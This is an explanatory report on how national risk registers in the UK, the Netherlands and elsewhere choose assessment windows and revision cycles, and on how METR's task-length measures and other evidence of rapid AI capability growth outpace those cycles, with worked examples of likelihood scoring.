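# Time Horizons in National Risk Assessments and the Pace of AI Progress

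## How national risk assessments choose a time window and a revision date

A national risk assessment is a government's list of the emergencies that could seriously harm the country, with a judgement of how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Civil servants use it to decide what to prepare for, as do emergency services, health providers, power companies and charities, many of which see only a public version that omits secret information. The practice is common. *Scanning for Impact*, a review McMullan, Reilly and colleagues wrote to improve Ireland's assessment, compared the methods of thirteen countries.

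Every likelihood in a national risk assessment needs a time window. A one-in-ten chance of a pandemic is far more alarming over the next five years than over the next century. The assessment also needs a revision date, because its judgements go out of date. Governments chose their time windows and revision schedules for hazards like floods, epidemics and terrorism. The most capable AI systems now change markedly within months, and an assessment that covers the next two to five years and is published once a year or less often may not keep up with them.

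### How a risk gets its score in the UK

The UK is a good example because its government published a new explanation of its method in July 2026. The government keeps a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), and publishes an external version, the National Risk Register (NRR). The *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. It came out with a short introduction for newcomers, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

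Officials in central government and local resilience forums use the classified version. The forums bring together emergency services, local authorities and health providers. England has 38, and each writes a register for its own area. The UK's public version, the *National Risk Register* (2025), is intended for others who need to plan, including businesses, voluntary groups and academics. It directs ordinary households to a separate advice website.

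Each risk belongs to a lead government department, the ministry that handles the subject day to day. The Cabinet Office explains in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) that this department judges both the likelihood and the impact of the risk. The department first writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible form of the risk after excluding highly unlikely variants. It then scores that scenario, so the result depends heavily on how the scenario is written. Before 2023, the pandemic scenario assumed an illness like influenza. Covid-19 did not fit that assumption, and officials have since widened their approach to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread. The 2026 scenario concerns "disease X", an unknown pathogen that causes symptoms in up to half the population.

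Next comes likelihood: the chance that the scenario happens at least once within a set period. For accidents and natural hazards, departments estimate it from data, modelling and expert analysis. Attacks need another method, which the Cabinet Office describes in its *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition. Assessors weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, then turn the three into one percentage. Either way the percentage becomes a score from 1 to 5:

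| Score | Chance of at least one occurrence in the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | over 25% |

The scale is roughly logarithmic, with each step about five times the one below. Disease X gets a 4. The top band starts as low as 25% because, in the Cabinet Office's words, "all risks in the NSRA are relatively low likelihood events". This is sensible for ranking rare disasters, but it gives an event with a 30% chance the same score as one that is nearly certain.

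Impact has its own five-point scale. The department considers seven kinds of harm, among them deaths and injuries, lost essential services, economic damage and changes in public behaviour, and combines them into a single score. Panels of outside and government specialists, each with an independent chair, then challenge the result. They look for gaps, inconsistent scores and places where the evidence is shaky. They also point out long-term trends, though these supply context for the entry and get no score of their own. Finally the risk goes onto a matrix of likelihood against impact, with lines around the dot to show how uncertain the assessors are. (For some of the most sensitive risks the public matrix shows only the average of a group.)

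The government treats its scenarios as a representative sample rather than a complete list, and plans for the consequences that many of them share, such as mass casualties or the loss of power and water. A stockpile or a trained response team is useful whichever scenario occurs.

### Two years for attacks, five for everything else

The UK assesses non-malicious risks over the next five years and malicious ones, such as terrorism and cyber attacks, over the next two. The government says it uses a shorter period for malicious threats because they "can change much more quickly".

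The scoring method explains why. A river's flood record covers generations, so one more year of data rarely changes it much, whereas intent and capability can both shift within a few months, after a war breaks out or a new tool becomes available. AI is already one of those tools. The same guide notes that it can automate the launch of cyber attacks and lower the skill they require.

British officials already accept that how fast a threat changes should affect how they assess it. Their response is to look less far ahead. They could instead have kept the longer period and promised to reassess sooner. The choice between these two options comes up in most of the later argument about AI, so they need separate terms.

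The **assessment window**, which official papers often call the time horizon, is the future period over which an assessment judges a risk's likelihood. The **revision cycle** is the time between editions of an assessment. A government can set the two independently. For example, it could assess risks over the next twenty years and revise the assessment every year.

### When the window and the revision cycle slip apart

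For its revision cycle the UK promises only updates "at appropriate intervals". In practice the public register appeared in August 2023, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) followed on 16 January 2025, and the current edition arrived on 14 July 2026. The gaps are about 17 and 18 months. (Since the 2025 edition the NSRA behind it has run on continuous reassessment, with officials revising entries as evidence comes in.)

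Eighteen months fits easily within a five-year window but leaves little margin in a two-year one. The 2023 edition drew on an NSRA that officials had completed in 2022. If the two-year window for malicious risks began then, it ended some time in 2024, but the edition stayed current until January 2025. In that case, a company that looked up the chance of a cyber attack in the last days of 2024 would have found an estimate for a period that had already ended.

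New risks can also take a while to reach the public list. A global IT outage in July 2024 prompted the government to add an entry called "digital resilience failure", which first appeared in the July 2026 edition, two years later.

The Dutch national risk assessment comes from the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, a network built around seven research bodies and intelligence services. For the *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), the network's experts scored more than sixty scenarios in January and February 2022, covering the five years from that quarter. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine after the scoring sessions. The assessment covered this type of threat, with a scenario in which a foreign power temporarily occupies an EU member state, but the scores took no account of the war.

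Those scores were still in use four years later. In its *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026), sent to parliament in June, the Dutch government confirmed that the risk analysis behind its 2023–2029 security strategy remained the framework for the whole of government. By then, more than four years of the analysis's five-year window had passed. The window closes in early 2027, but the strategy based on that analysis runs until 2029.

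### What other countries do

Official documents tend to be precise about either the time window or the revision date and vague about the other. The US government's *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2015 Summary of Findings* (2015) covers "the next three to five years" and updates a first edition from 2011. Finland's Security Committee, by contrast, commits on its page *Threats* to new threat scenarios every three years, but McMullan and colleagues found that the 2023 edition has no likelihood scores, and so it has no scoring window. That edition also missed the three-year schedule, since the previous one dated from 2018, according to Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency in *Finland's national risk assessment maps out potential risks and supports preparedness* (2023).

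| Assessment | Assessment window | Revision cycle |
|---|---|---|
| UK: NSRA and NRR | Five years; two for malicious risks | "Appropriate intervals"; editions in 2023, 2025 and 2026 |
| US: Strategic National Risk Assessment | Three to five years | Editions in 2011 and 2015 |
| Netherlands | Five years | Editions in 2016, 2019 and 2022 |
| Estonia | Two years, or an estimate of the years until a crisis | Summary to the EU every three years |
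| Finland | None; no likelihood scores in 2023 | Three years by rule; editions in 2018 and 2023 |

The *Methodology* of Estonia's Government Office lets assessors rate a hazard either by the probability that it becomes a crisis within two years or by the number of years until it does. "Unlikely" can mean a 21–40% chance within two years or a crisis ten to twenty years away. The second option gives slow risks a place on the scale, which the UK's method does not. However, the two countries' ratings are not directly comparable. A cyber attack with a 15% chance of happening within two years would be "improbable" in Estonia but score 4 out of 5 for likelihood in the UK.

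Some countries state a frequency instead of choosing a time window. According to McMullan and colleagues, Cyprus rates a hazard "very unlikely" if it strikes less than once in 150 years. This works for earthquakes, because the past is a fair guide to how often they occur. It is hard to see how anyone could estimate a frequency for a technology with no comparable past.

The revision date depends partly on law and partly on how much work an assessment takes. EU rules require every member state to send the European Commission a summary of its national risk assessment every three years. The NSRA draws on hundreds of experts, and Canada held twelve workshops with 294 participants for a first assessment that concentrated on earthquakes, wildfires and floods. An American official told the OECD, for its study *Managing Emerging Critical Risks*, that a pilot project with the research organisation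 RAND took three or four years to produce ten papers on emerging risks. The study judged that too slow for a horizon of five to ten years, which seems right.

### Why the windows are short

The UK's guide explains the two-year window but not the five-year one. The reasons have to come from what people do with the results.

Contingency planning, such as checking a hospital's backup generators or rehearsing an evacuation, covers what might go wrong while the present equipment and staff are in place. Denmark's emergency agency chose its fourteen types of incident by asking which deserved most attention within five years "from a preparedness perspective", which the same document describes as a medium-to-long-term view. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) also uses five years for outbreaks and other health emergencies.

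Budgets probably also influence the choice of time window, since risk assessments are supposed to guide spending and ministers spend within fixed terms. The Cabinet Office ties its resilience objectives to "this Parliament", and a British Parliament lasts five years at most. The match with the five-year window may be a coincidence. In practice, risk assessments guide spending less than they are supposed to. The American official told the OECD that the homeland security system has no dependable way to assess risks and apply the findings to policy and spending.

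The quality of evidence is the best argument of the three. Estimates become less reliable the further ahead they look, but a score on a matrix looks equally solid however weak the evidence for it. American assessors in 2015 put numbers only on hazards for which they had data and wrote short literature reviews for the rest. In 2022 the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid looked ten to twenty years ahead at what it calls slumbering threats, but described them in words rather than scoring them. This was the right choice, because any percentages would have been invented.

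Still, shortening the time window improves accuracy more for some risks than for others. A forecaster with a century of storm records knows much more about the next five years than about the next fifty. For a hazard that has never occurred, there are no records to inform either forecast, so a shorter window improves accuracy much less. It does limit how much could change before the window ends, but a rapidly developing technology can change a lot even in two years.

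### Acute risks, chronic risks and transformative AI

Assessments with short time windows also limit the kinds of risk they include. The UK register covers **acute risks**, which are discrete events, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, that may need an emergency response. **Chronic risks** are continuing problems that erode security, the economy or people's way of life over years. The UK government classes climate change, antimicrobial resistance and "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as chronic.

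The register leaves out chronic risks so that it stays usable for emergency planners. The 2020 edition included them, but the government dropped them from the 2022 NSRA and then from the register. A separate Chronic Risks Analysis has covered them since July 2025. The American assessment similarly admitted only events with a distinct beginning and end, which excluded illegal drugs, cancer and car accidents, but it made an exception for climate change. This exception suggests that the boundary depends partly on what a government wants its planners to think about. Congress has also ordered a separate assessment of catastrophic risks over 30 years.

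The Cabinet Office wrote in its 2023 method that chronic risks "generally, but not always" unfold over a longer period, and it described AI as having implications for both chronic and acute risks. The current rules keep the two connected by requiring departments to show, at every update, how chronic risks, including AI, feed into the acute events they own. A department that scores a cyber attack should therefore consider what AI adds to that risk within the two-year window for malicious risks.

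**Transformative AI** is a much broader idea: AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. It fits neither group comfortably because it could erode jobs and institutions over many years, produce a sudden emergency, or do both. The industrial revolution had no start date that a planner could have put in a scenario. Before a department could score the likelihood of transformative AI over any time window, someone would have to describe it as an event that either happens or does not.

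## How much AI changes between two editions of a risk register

The information in a risk register is already old when the register comes out. Officials spend months gathering evidence and writing scenarios, more time passes before publication, and the edition then stays in force until the next one replaces it. Its age on its last day is the sum of three periods:

age at replacement = drafting time + publication delay + revision cycle

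Public dates supply two of these for the UK's 2023 register. The scores dated from 2022 and the register from August 2023, so the publication delay was somewhere between 7 and 19 months. The edition then stood for about 17 months, so on its last day, in January 2025, its scores were between two and three years old, before counting any drafting time. Someone who looked up a risk halfway through the edition's life would have found a score 16 to 28 months old. (The passage on AI was fresher than the scores, because the Cabinet Office mentions a white paper from March 2023 in it.)

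Continuous reassessment of the NSRA should have shortened the drafting time and publication delay for the 2025 edition. But that edition was not replaced for 18 months, so by then its information was at least 18 months old.

Two or three extra years hardly matter for flood risk. Finding out how much they matter for AI requires a measure of AI capabilities that stays comparable from year to year.

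### Measuring ability in hours of human work

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and posts its results on a regularly updated page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR measures a model's ability by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks the model can complete.

METR starts by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the human time. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, meaning a model equipped with tools and left to work by itself, and runs each task six times. Agents tend to succeed on tasks that take people a few minutes and fail on those that take days. METR fits a curve to this decline, which can be written as

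P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining quantity, h, is the model's **task length**: when t equals h, the chance of success is exactly one half.

A task length of two hours refers to how long the task takes a person. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. When METR examined the results of GPT-5, an OpenAI model, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The person used for comparison is closer to a new hire or a freelancer than to someone who knows the project.

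In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the task lengths of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The table below gives four of these estimates and a later figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which Cotra (2026) reported in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Release | Task length at 50% success | Error range | UK register in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | 2020 edition |
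| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours | 2025 edition |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | 2025 edition |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | 2025 edition |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 2025 edition |

GPT-4 came out after officials had finished the 2022 assessment and about five months before the register based on it was published. A few weeks after the next register replaced that one, the best models could complete tasks about 17 times as long as GPT-4 could.

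### What a doubling time implies for a revision cycle

Task length has grown roughly exponentially, so a doubling time describes it well. If task length doubles every d months, then over a revision cycle of L months it grows by a factor of

2^(L/d)

Choosing the doubling time, d, is difficult because METR's estimates vary with the period and the tasks measured. METR finds a doubling time of 196 days across all models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 (with an error range of 107 to 161 days), and 89 days for models since 2024. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. On METR's older and smaller task set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days.

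| Months between editions | Growth if task length doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (a yearly edition) | 3 times | 8 times |
| 18 (UK, January 2025 to July 2026) | 6 times | 23 times |
| 24 (minimum age of the UK's 2023 scores when replaced) | 11 times | 64 times |
| 36 (the EU's three-year reporting rule) | 35 times | 512 times |

With METR's doubling time of 131 days instead of a round four months, the increase over an 18-month cycle is about 18 times, with an error range of 11 to 35. The bottom row should not be taken too literally, since few trends of this kind hold for nine doublings. But even on the slow trend, the models at the end of an 18-month cycle are very different from those at the start.

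The models released during the 2025 edition improved faster than either column shows. The estimate rose about twelvefold in the year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but even its lower bound is a fivefold rise, more than the seven-month trend predicts for twelve months.

Specialists also have trouble keeping up with AI progress. On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest task length at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would stay under 40 hours. Seven weeks later, on 5 March, the forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". Governments seldom have forecasters who follow AI this closely, and a register's scores have to last far longer than seven weeks.

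### How far to trust the trend

The formula needs only the doubling time, which is less uncertain than the task lengths themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because an error that lengthens every model's figure by the same proportion doesn't change the growth rate. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possibility that remains untested.

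Another problem is that the same multiple of task length can represent different increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 are nearly equally hard for AI systems. Above that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the 17-fold growth over the life of the UK's 2023 register fell between 2 and 30 minutes, so that figure probably overstates the change. The growth from one hour to twelve during the 2025 edition was all above 30 minutes, so it is not overstated for this reason.

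The tests are also running out of hard tasks. METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more in January, and had measured human times for only five of them. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page and warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Running one model through the tests takes at least one or two weeks, and several prominent models had no figure. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used these for METR's November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

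The research group Epoch AI compared four measures of AI capability, including METR's, and found strong evidence in three of them that progress had sped up since 2023. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models.

### A test with paid work

METR's tasks come mostly from software, where AI is strongest. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work, with 240 finished projects in 23 categories, including architecture, video animation, product design and data analysis. Most of the projects are samples of past work from freelancers whom the researchers hired through Upwork. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

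The agent receives the client's brief and input files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent reached 2.5%.

*AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026. That is more than a sixfold rise in under nine months, all while the UK's 2025 register was current.

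Better models account for only part of this. In the July tests, a second agent played a demanding client, opening the files and sending work back until it met the brief. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. The checking loop and the larger budget make it harder to compare models, but they matter less to a risk assessor, because anyone planning an attack can also build such a loop if they can pay for it.

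In programming, tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, but 新智元 notes that this pattern did not hold in the July results on the Index. An assessor therefore cannot infer from METR's figure for software that agents can handle twelve-hour jobs in architecture or animation.

### Is the pace itself increasing?

The formula assumes that the doubling time stays constant. In autumn 2026, METR had an unusual chance to check this assumption when a small team spent eleven weeks examining how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

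METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the current rate of improvement on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is an index of many test scores, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guesses that AI's contribution to the research explains about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

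Doubling the pace of AI progress more than doubles the change between editions, because halving the doubling time, d, squares the growth factor. Over an 18-month revision cycle, a 6-fold increase in task length would become about 35-fold, and a 23-fold increase would become about 500-fold. To keep the change per edition the same, a government would have to shorten its cycle from 18 months to 9.

These figures are illustrations, because METR's finding concerns an index of test scores at one company, and the index does not convert neatly into task length. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the scores are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from all developers are included. At 1.4 times, the 23-fold increase becomes about 80-fold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outside risk assessors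 see the conclusion without much of the evidence for it.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot that avoids the problem of comparing test scores. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, and METR randomly assigned them to work with either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both models came out while the UK's 2025 register was current. The pilot covered only one task, but unlike index points, it measures how much more a person gets done after a few months of model improvements.

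*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) extends the trend to suggest that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, could arrive in less than a year. Mowshowitz calls the extrapolation naive and says the estimates could be wrong. If it were even roughly right, the whole change would happen between two editions of the UK register.

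### From capability to risk

None of these figures is a probability of harm. A 23-fold increase in task length does not make a cyber attack 23 times as likely, and real-world effects will probably lag well behind test scores.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that AI's effects on society lag far behind technical progress. It distinguishes advances in AI methods from the products built on them and from the adoption of those products, which depends on how quickly people and institutions can change. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners had to reorganise their buildings and the work done in them. Hospitals and power companies have to be even more careful, since mistakes there can kill people. On this view, an 18-month-old register is missing a lot of laboratory progress but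 rather little change in society.

METR's task lengths are based on a 50% success rate, which is far too low for an organisation that wants to hand over a process completely. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

Agents also do worse on ordinary office work than on tests. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the work by the standards they apply to people. The leading models scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models met the standard for an employee. METR's November update reported a similar weakness in judgement. METR asked models to design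 new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, as Newsroom America reports.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from METR's measure were 33 times those OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times Google's. If that ratio were constant, real work would lag behind the tests but change just as fast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which is a lag of some 20 months on the four-month trend, or about three years on the seven-month one. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. That is the more serious objection, because it means a longer doubling time and less change per edition, although four months at a single company is limited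 evidence.

The argument from slow adoption is strongest for harms that depend on wide use, such as job losses across an industry. It is weaker for misuse, because one criminal group or hostile state can adopt a new model in an afternoon, without retraining a workforce or satisfying a regulator, however slowly everyone else adopts it.

Attackers can also use tools that are too unreliable for any business to buy. If an agent has a 10% chance of breaking into any one company, an attacker who tries 20 companies has an 88% chance of at least one success, provided the attempts are independent. In practice they often won't be independent. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that many failures are consistent, and retrying doesn't help if an agent always fails at a certain kind of task. Trying different targets helps more than repeating the same attempt. Attackers also know at once whether a break-in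 worked, and AI has improved fastest at tasks with a clear measure of success.

In response, Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the protection downstream, where an attack has to succeed. For example, filters can catch fraudulent email, and developers can use AI to search their software for flaws before attackers do. Because AI improves defenders' tools too, in the UK's method for malicious risks it can raise attackers' capability while lowering their targets' vulnerability, and the likelihood could move either way.

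Assessors cannot convert task length into a likelihood score by formula, and a large gain in capability may not change the score. But they need a current estimate of what attackers can do, and for malicious risks that estimate quickly becomes outdated. An official considering AI-assisted cyber attacks in early 2025 had to account for agents that could complete about an hour of skilled work. A year later, with the same edition still in force, the figure was around twelve hours.

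## How the length of the window changes a risk's likelihood score

An assessor who knows what AI can currently do still has to turn that knowledge into a likelihood score from 1 to 5. The score depends partly on the length of the assessment window. The US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) treats this window as part of the definition of risk. The window's effect is modest and easy to calculate when a danger stays the same from year to year, but it can be very large when the danger grows.

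### From a yearly chance to a score

The calculation starts with the **annual chance**, the probability that a risk occurs in a given year if it has not occurred before. To get through a five-year window without the event, a country has to get through each of the five years in turn, so the chances of escaping it multiply. The chance of at least one occurrence is whatever remains:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

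Here p₁ is the chance in the first year and pₙ the chance in the last. When the chances are small, adding them gives nearly the same answer.

The worked examples in this section use invented numbers. Suppose a risk has a constant annual chance of 0.5%. Over two years the formula gives 1 − 0.995², or 0.9975%, which is just under the 1% threshold, so it scores 2 on the UK's scale. Over five years it gives 2.5%, which scores 3.

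Running the formula backwards shows which constant annual chances earn each score.

| Score | Annual chance, two-year window | Annual chance, five-year window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.10% | under 0.04% |
| 2 | 0.10–0.50% | 0.04–0.20% |
| 3 | 0.50–2.5% | 0.20–1.0% |
| 4 | 2.5–13% | 1.0–5.6% |
| 5 | over 13% | over 5.6% |

A five-year window is two and a half times as long as a two-year one, while each step on the likelihood scale is about a fivefold increase in probability. Switching between the two windows therefore changes the score by at most one for a risk whose annual probability is constant, and many risks keep the same score. For example, a risk with a probability of 0.7% a year scores 3 with either window.

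The UK uses both windows in the same matrix, which causes a problem for AI risks. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year that criminals use an AI system to disrupt a payment network, and the same chance that an AI system disrupts it by accident. The UK assesses the attack over two years because it is malicious, and the accident over five. The two risks therefore land in different columns, and the accident looks more likely.

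The opposite mistake is also possible. The UK government's 2026 matrix puts deliberate disruption of space services, accidental disruption and severe space weather in the same cell. If all three had exactly the same percentage likelihood, deliberate disruption would be about two and a half times as likely as either of the others in any one year. Because each band is wide, the real ratio could be from about 0.5 to about 12.

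Lengthening the window can also make a risk look worse from one edition to the next. According to Professional Security's *UK risk register digest*, the UK register once used two years for non-malicious risks as well, before the government extended the period to five. The current pandemic scenario, disease X, scores 4 over five years. If its annual chance is constant and its five-year chance is below about 12%, it would score 3 over two years. Someone comparing the scores could easily mistake the effect of the longer window for an increase in the risk.

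The length of the window can even determine whether a risk gets a score. According to a description of an earlier NSRA method published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a risk could be left out and marked for later review if its scenario had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next one to two years. (The percentage printed beside this threshold, 0.00001%, is a hundred times too small.) A constant risk of 1 in 250,000 a year would be below the threshold over two years but above it over five.

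### When the risk is growing

Now suppose the annual chance starts at 0.1% and doubles every year. This doubling is an assumption and does not come from METR's figures for task length.

Over the first two years, the chance of at least one occurrence is 0.3%, which scores 2. The annual chance rises from 0.1% in the first year to 1.6% in the fifth, which makes the five-year cumulative chance 3.1%, a score of 3. By the tenth year the annual chance is 51.2%, and the ten-year cumulative chance is 72%, well inside the top band. A risk that stayed at 0.1% a year would reach only 1.0% over the decade.

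The five-year probability is ten times the two-year one, compared with two and a half times for a constant risk. More than half of it comes from the fifth year alone, so a two-year window leaves out most of the risk. If a risk grows by about half or more each year, extending the window from two years to five will raise its likelihood score by at least one point, unless it starts in the top band or stays in the bottom one.

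Rapid change is a sound reason to distrust a five-year forecast, but if the change is mostly upward, the UK's use of the shorter window for malicious threats also lowers the scores of the fastest-growing risks. At this rate of growth, the AI attack in the earlier example would get 0.3% and the AI accident 3.1%, although the two were equally likely in every year.

Reassessing the risk moves the window forward to include later years. The table shows the score an assessor would give at the start of each year, assuming the event has not happened yet.

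| Assessment starts in | Chance over two years | Score | Chance over five years | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.3% | 2 | 3.1% | 3 |
| Year 2 | 0.6% | 2 | 6.1% | 4 |
| Year 3 | 1.2% | 3 | 12% | 4 |
| Year 4 | 2.4% | 3 | 23% | 4 |
| Year 5 | 4.7% | 3 | 42% | 5 |
| Year 6 | 9.4% | 4 | 71% | 5 |

Between Year 1 and Year 3, the five-year likelihood rises from 3.1% to about 12%, and the score rises from 3 to 4, even though nobody has learned anything new. The increase comes from the window moving to cover more dangerous years. The first assessor could have been right about every year and still have published a score that was out of date two years later.

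A two-year window with an annual revision would also pick up the growth, but its score would reach 4 only in Year 6, four years later than with the five-year window. How much that delay matters depends on the **lead time**, the time needed to put a safeguard in place after deciding to do so. Suppose a government acts when a risk scores 4, and the safeguard takes four years to build. With the five-year window, it starts in Year 2, and the chance of the event happening before the safeguard is ready is 3%. With the two-year window, it starts in Year 6, and the chance is 41%. If the safeguard took only a month, as a software patch might, the government would lose much less by waiting.

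### If the growth stops

An annual chance cannot keep doubling for long. In this example it would pass 100% in the eleventh year, so the growth has to slow before then, and the figures for later years depend heavily on when it does.

| Window from Year 1 | Growth stops after Year 2 | Growth stops after Year 5 | Growth continues for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 0.3% (score 2) | 0.3% (score 2) | 0.3% (score 2) |
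| Five years | 0.9% (score 2) | 3.1% (score 3) | 3.1% (score 3) |
| Ten years | 1.9% (score 3) | 11% (score 4) | 72% (score 5) |

If the annual chance levels off at 0.2% after the second year, a reassessment in Year 3 gives a five-year chance of 1.0%. An assessor who had assumed continued doubling would have estimated 12% and raised a false alarm.

The top row provides the best argument for a short window. Three people who disagree completely about the future of AI can agree on the two-year score, but over ten years they would give scores of 3, 4 and 5, and they might not be able to determine from present evidence who was right.

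An assessor who is unsure whether growth will continue can average the risk's likelihood across the possibilities, but the result may depend mostly on the probability given to one of them. Suppose there is a nine-in-ten chance that growth stops after Year 2 and a one-in-ten chance that it continues for the decade. The ten-year likelihood is then about 9%, a score of 4, and roughly four-fifths of it comes from continued growth, which the assessor thinks unlikely. Halving the chance of continued growth to one in twenty cuts the ten-year likelihood to about 5%.

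The starting value, p₁, is also a problem. Most risk estimates rest on a reference class, a set of comparable past cases, as when an insurer predicts a driver's accidents from the records of similar drivers. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that existential risk from AI has no such class. Anyone who puts an annual chance for it into the formula is therefore guessing at p₁, even before calculating p₁₀. The objection is weaker for narrower emergencies. An AI-assisted attack on a hospital resembles earlier cyber attacks on hospitals in some ways, so an assessor can start from their frequency.

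The annual chance of even a familiar hazard can be very uncertain. Switzerland's national risk assessment put the chance of a particular severe solar storm at 1 in 80 a year in 2015 and 1 in 1,700 in 2020, according to a review by Kevin Kohler that Boyd and Wilson cite. On the UK's five-year scale, the first estimate would score 4 and the second 2, a bigger change than switching between the UK's two windows could produce for a risk with a constant annual chance. The Swiss revised their figure after a mathematical analysis, but later evidence from tree rings suggests that large storms may be more common after all.

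### Does the window change which risk comes first?

Governments use scores to compare risks, so it matters whether a different time window would change how the risks rank. In *Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk* (*Risk Analysis*, March 2023), Boyd and Wilson (2022) tested this using six hypothetical risks with different probabilities and consequences.

They ranked the six by expected deaths, meaning the number of deaths multiplied by the probability, and then varied four choices that an assessor has to make:

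- the window, either one year or fifty
- the scenario, either a challenging one or the worst case
- the discount rate, either 0% or 3% a year
- the decision rule that turns the results into a ranking

A discount rate reduces the weight of future harm. At 3% a year, a death fifty years from now counts less than a quarter as much as a death today.

The ranking changed in seven of the eight analyses. Readers of a published risk list usually can't know this, because governments seldom explain such choices or ask the public about them.

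Three other choices varied as well, so the result doesn't show that the window caused most of the difference. A longer window often doesn't change the ranking of risks. If each risk's annual probability is constant and the assessor counts every occurrence, extending the window from one year to fifty multiplies every risk's expected deaths by fifty. A discount rate also reduces them all by the same proportion. The window changes the ranking only if another condition holds, such as some risks growing while others are stable.

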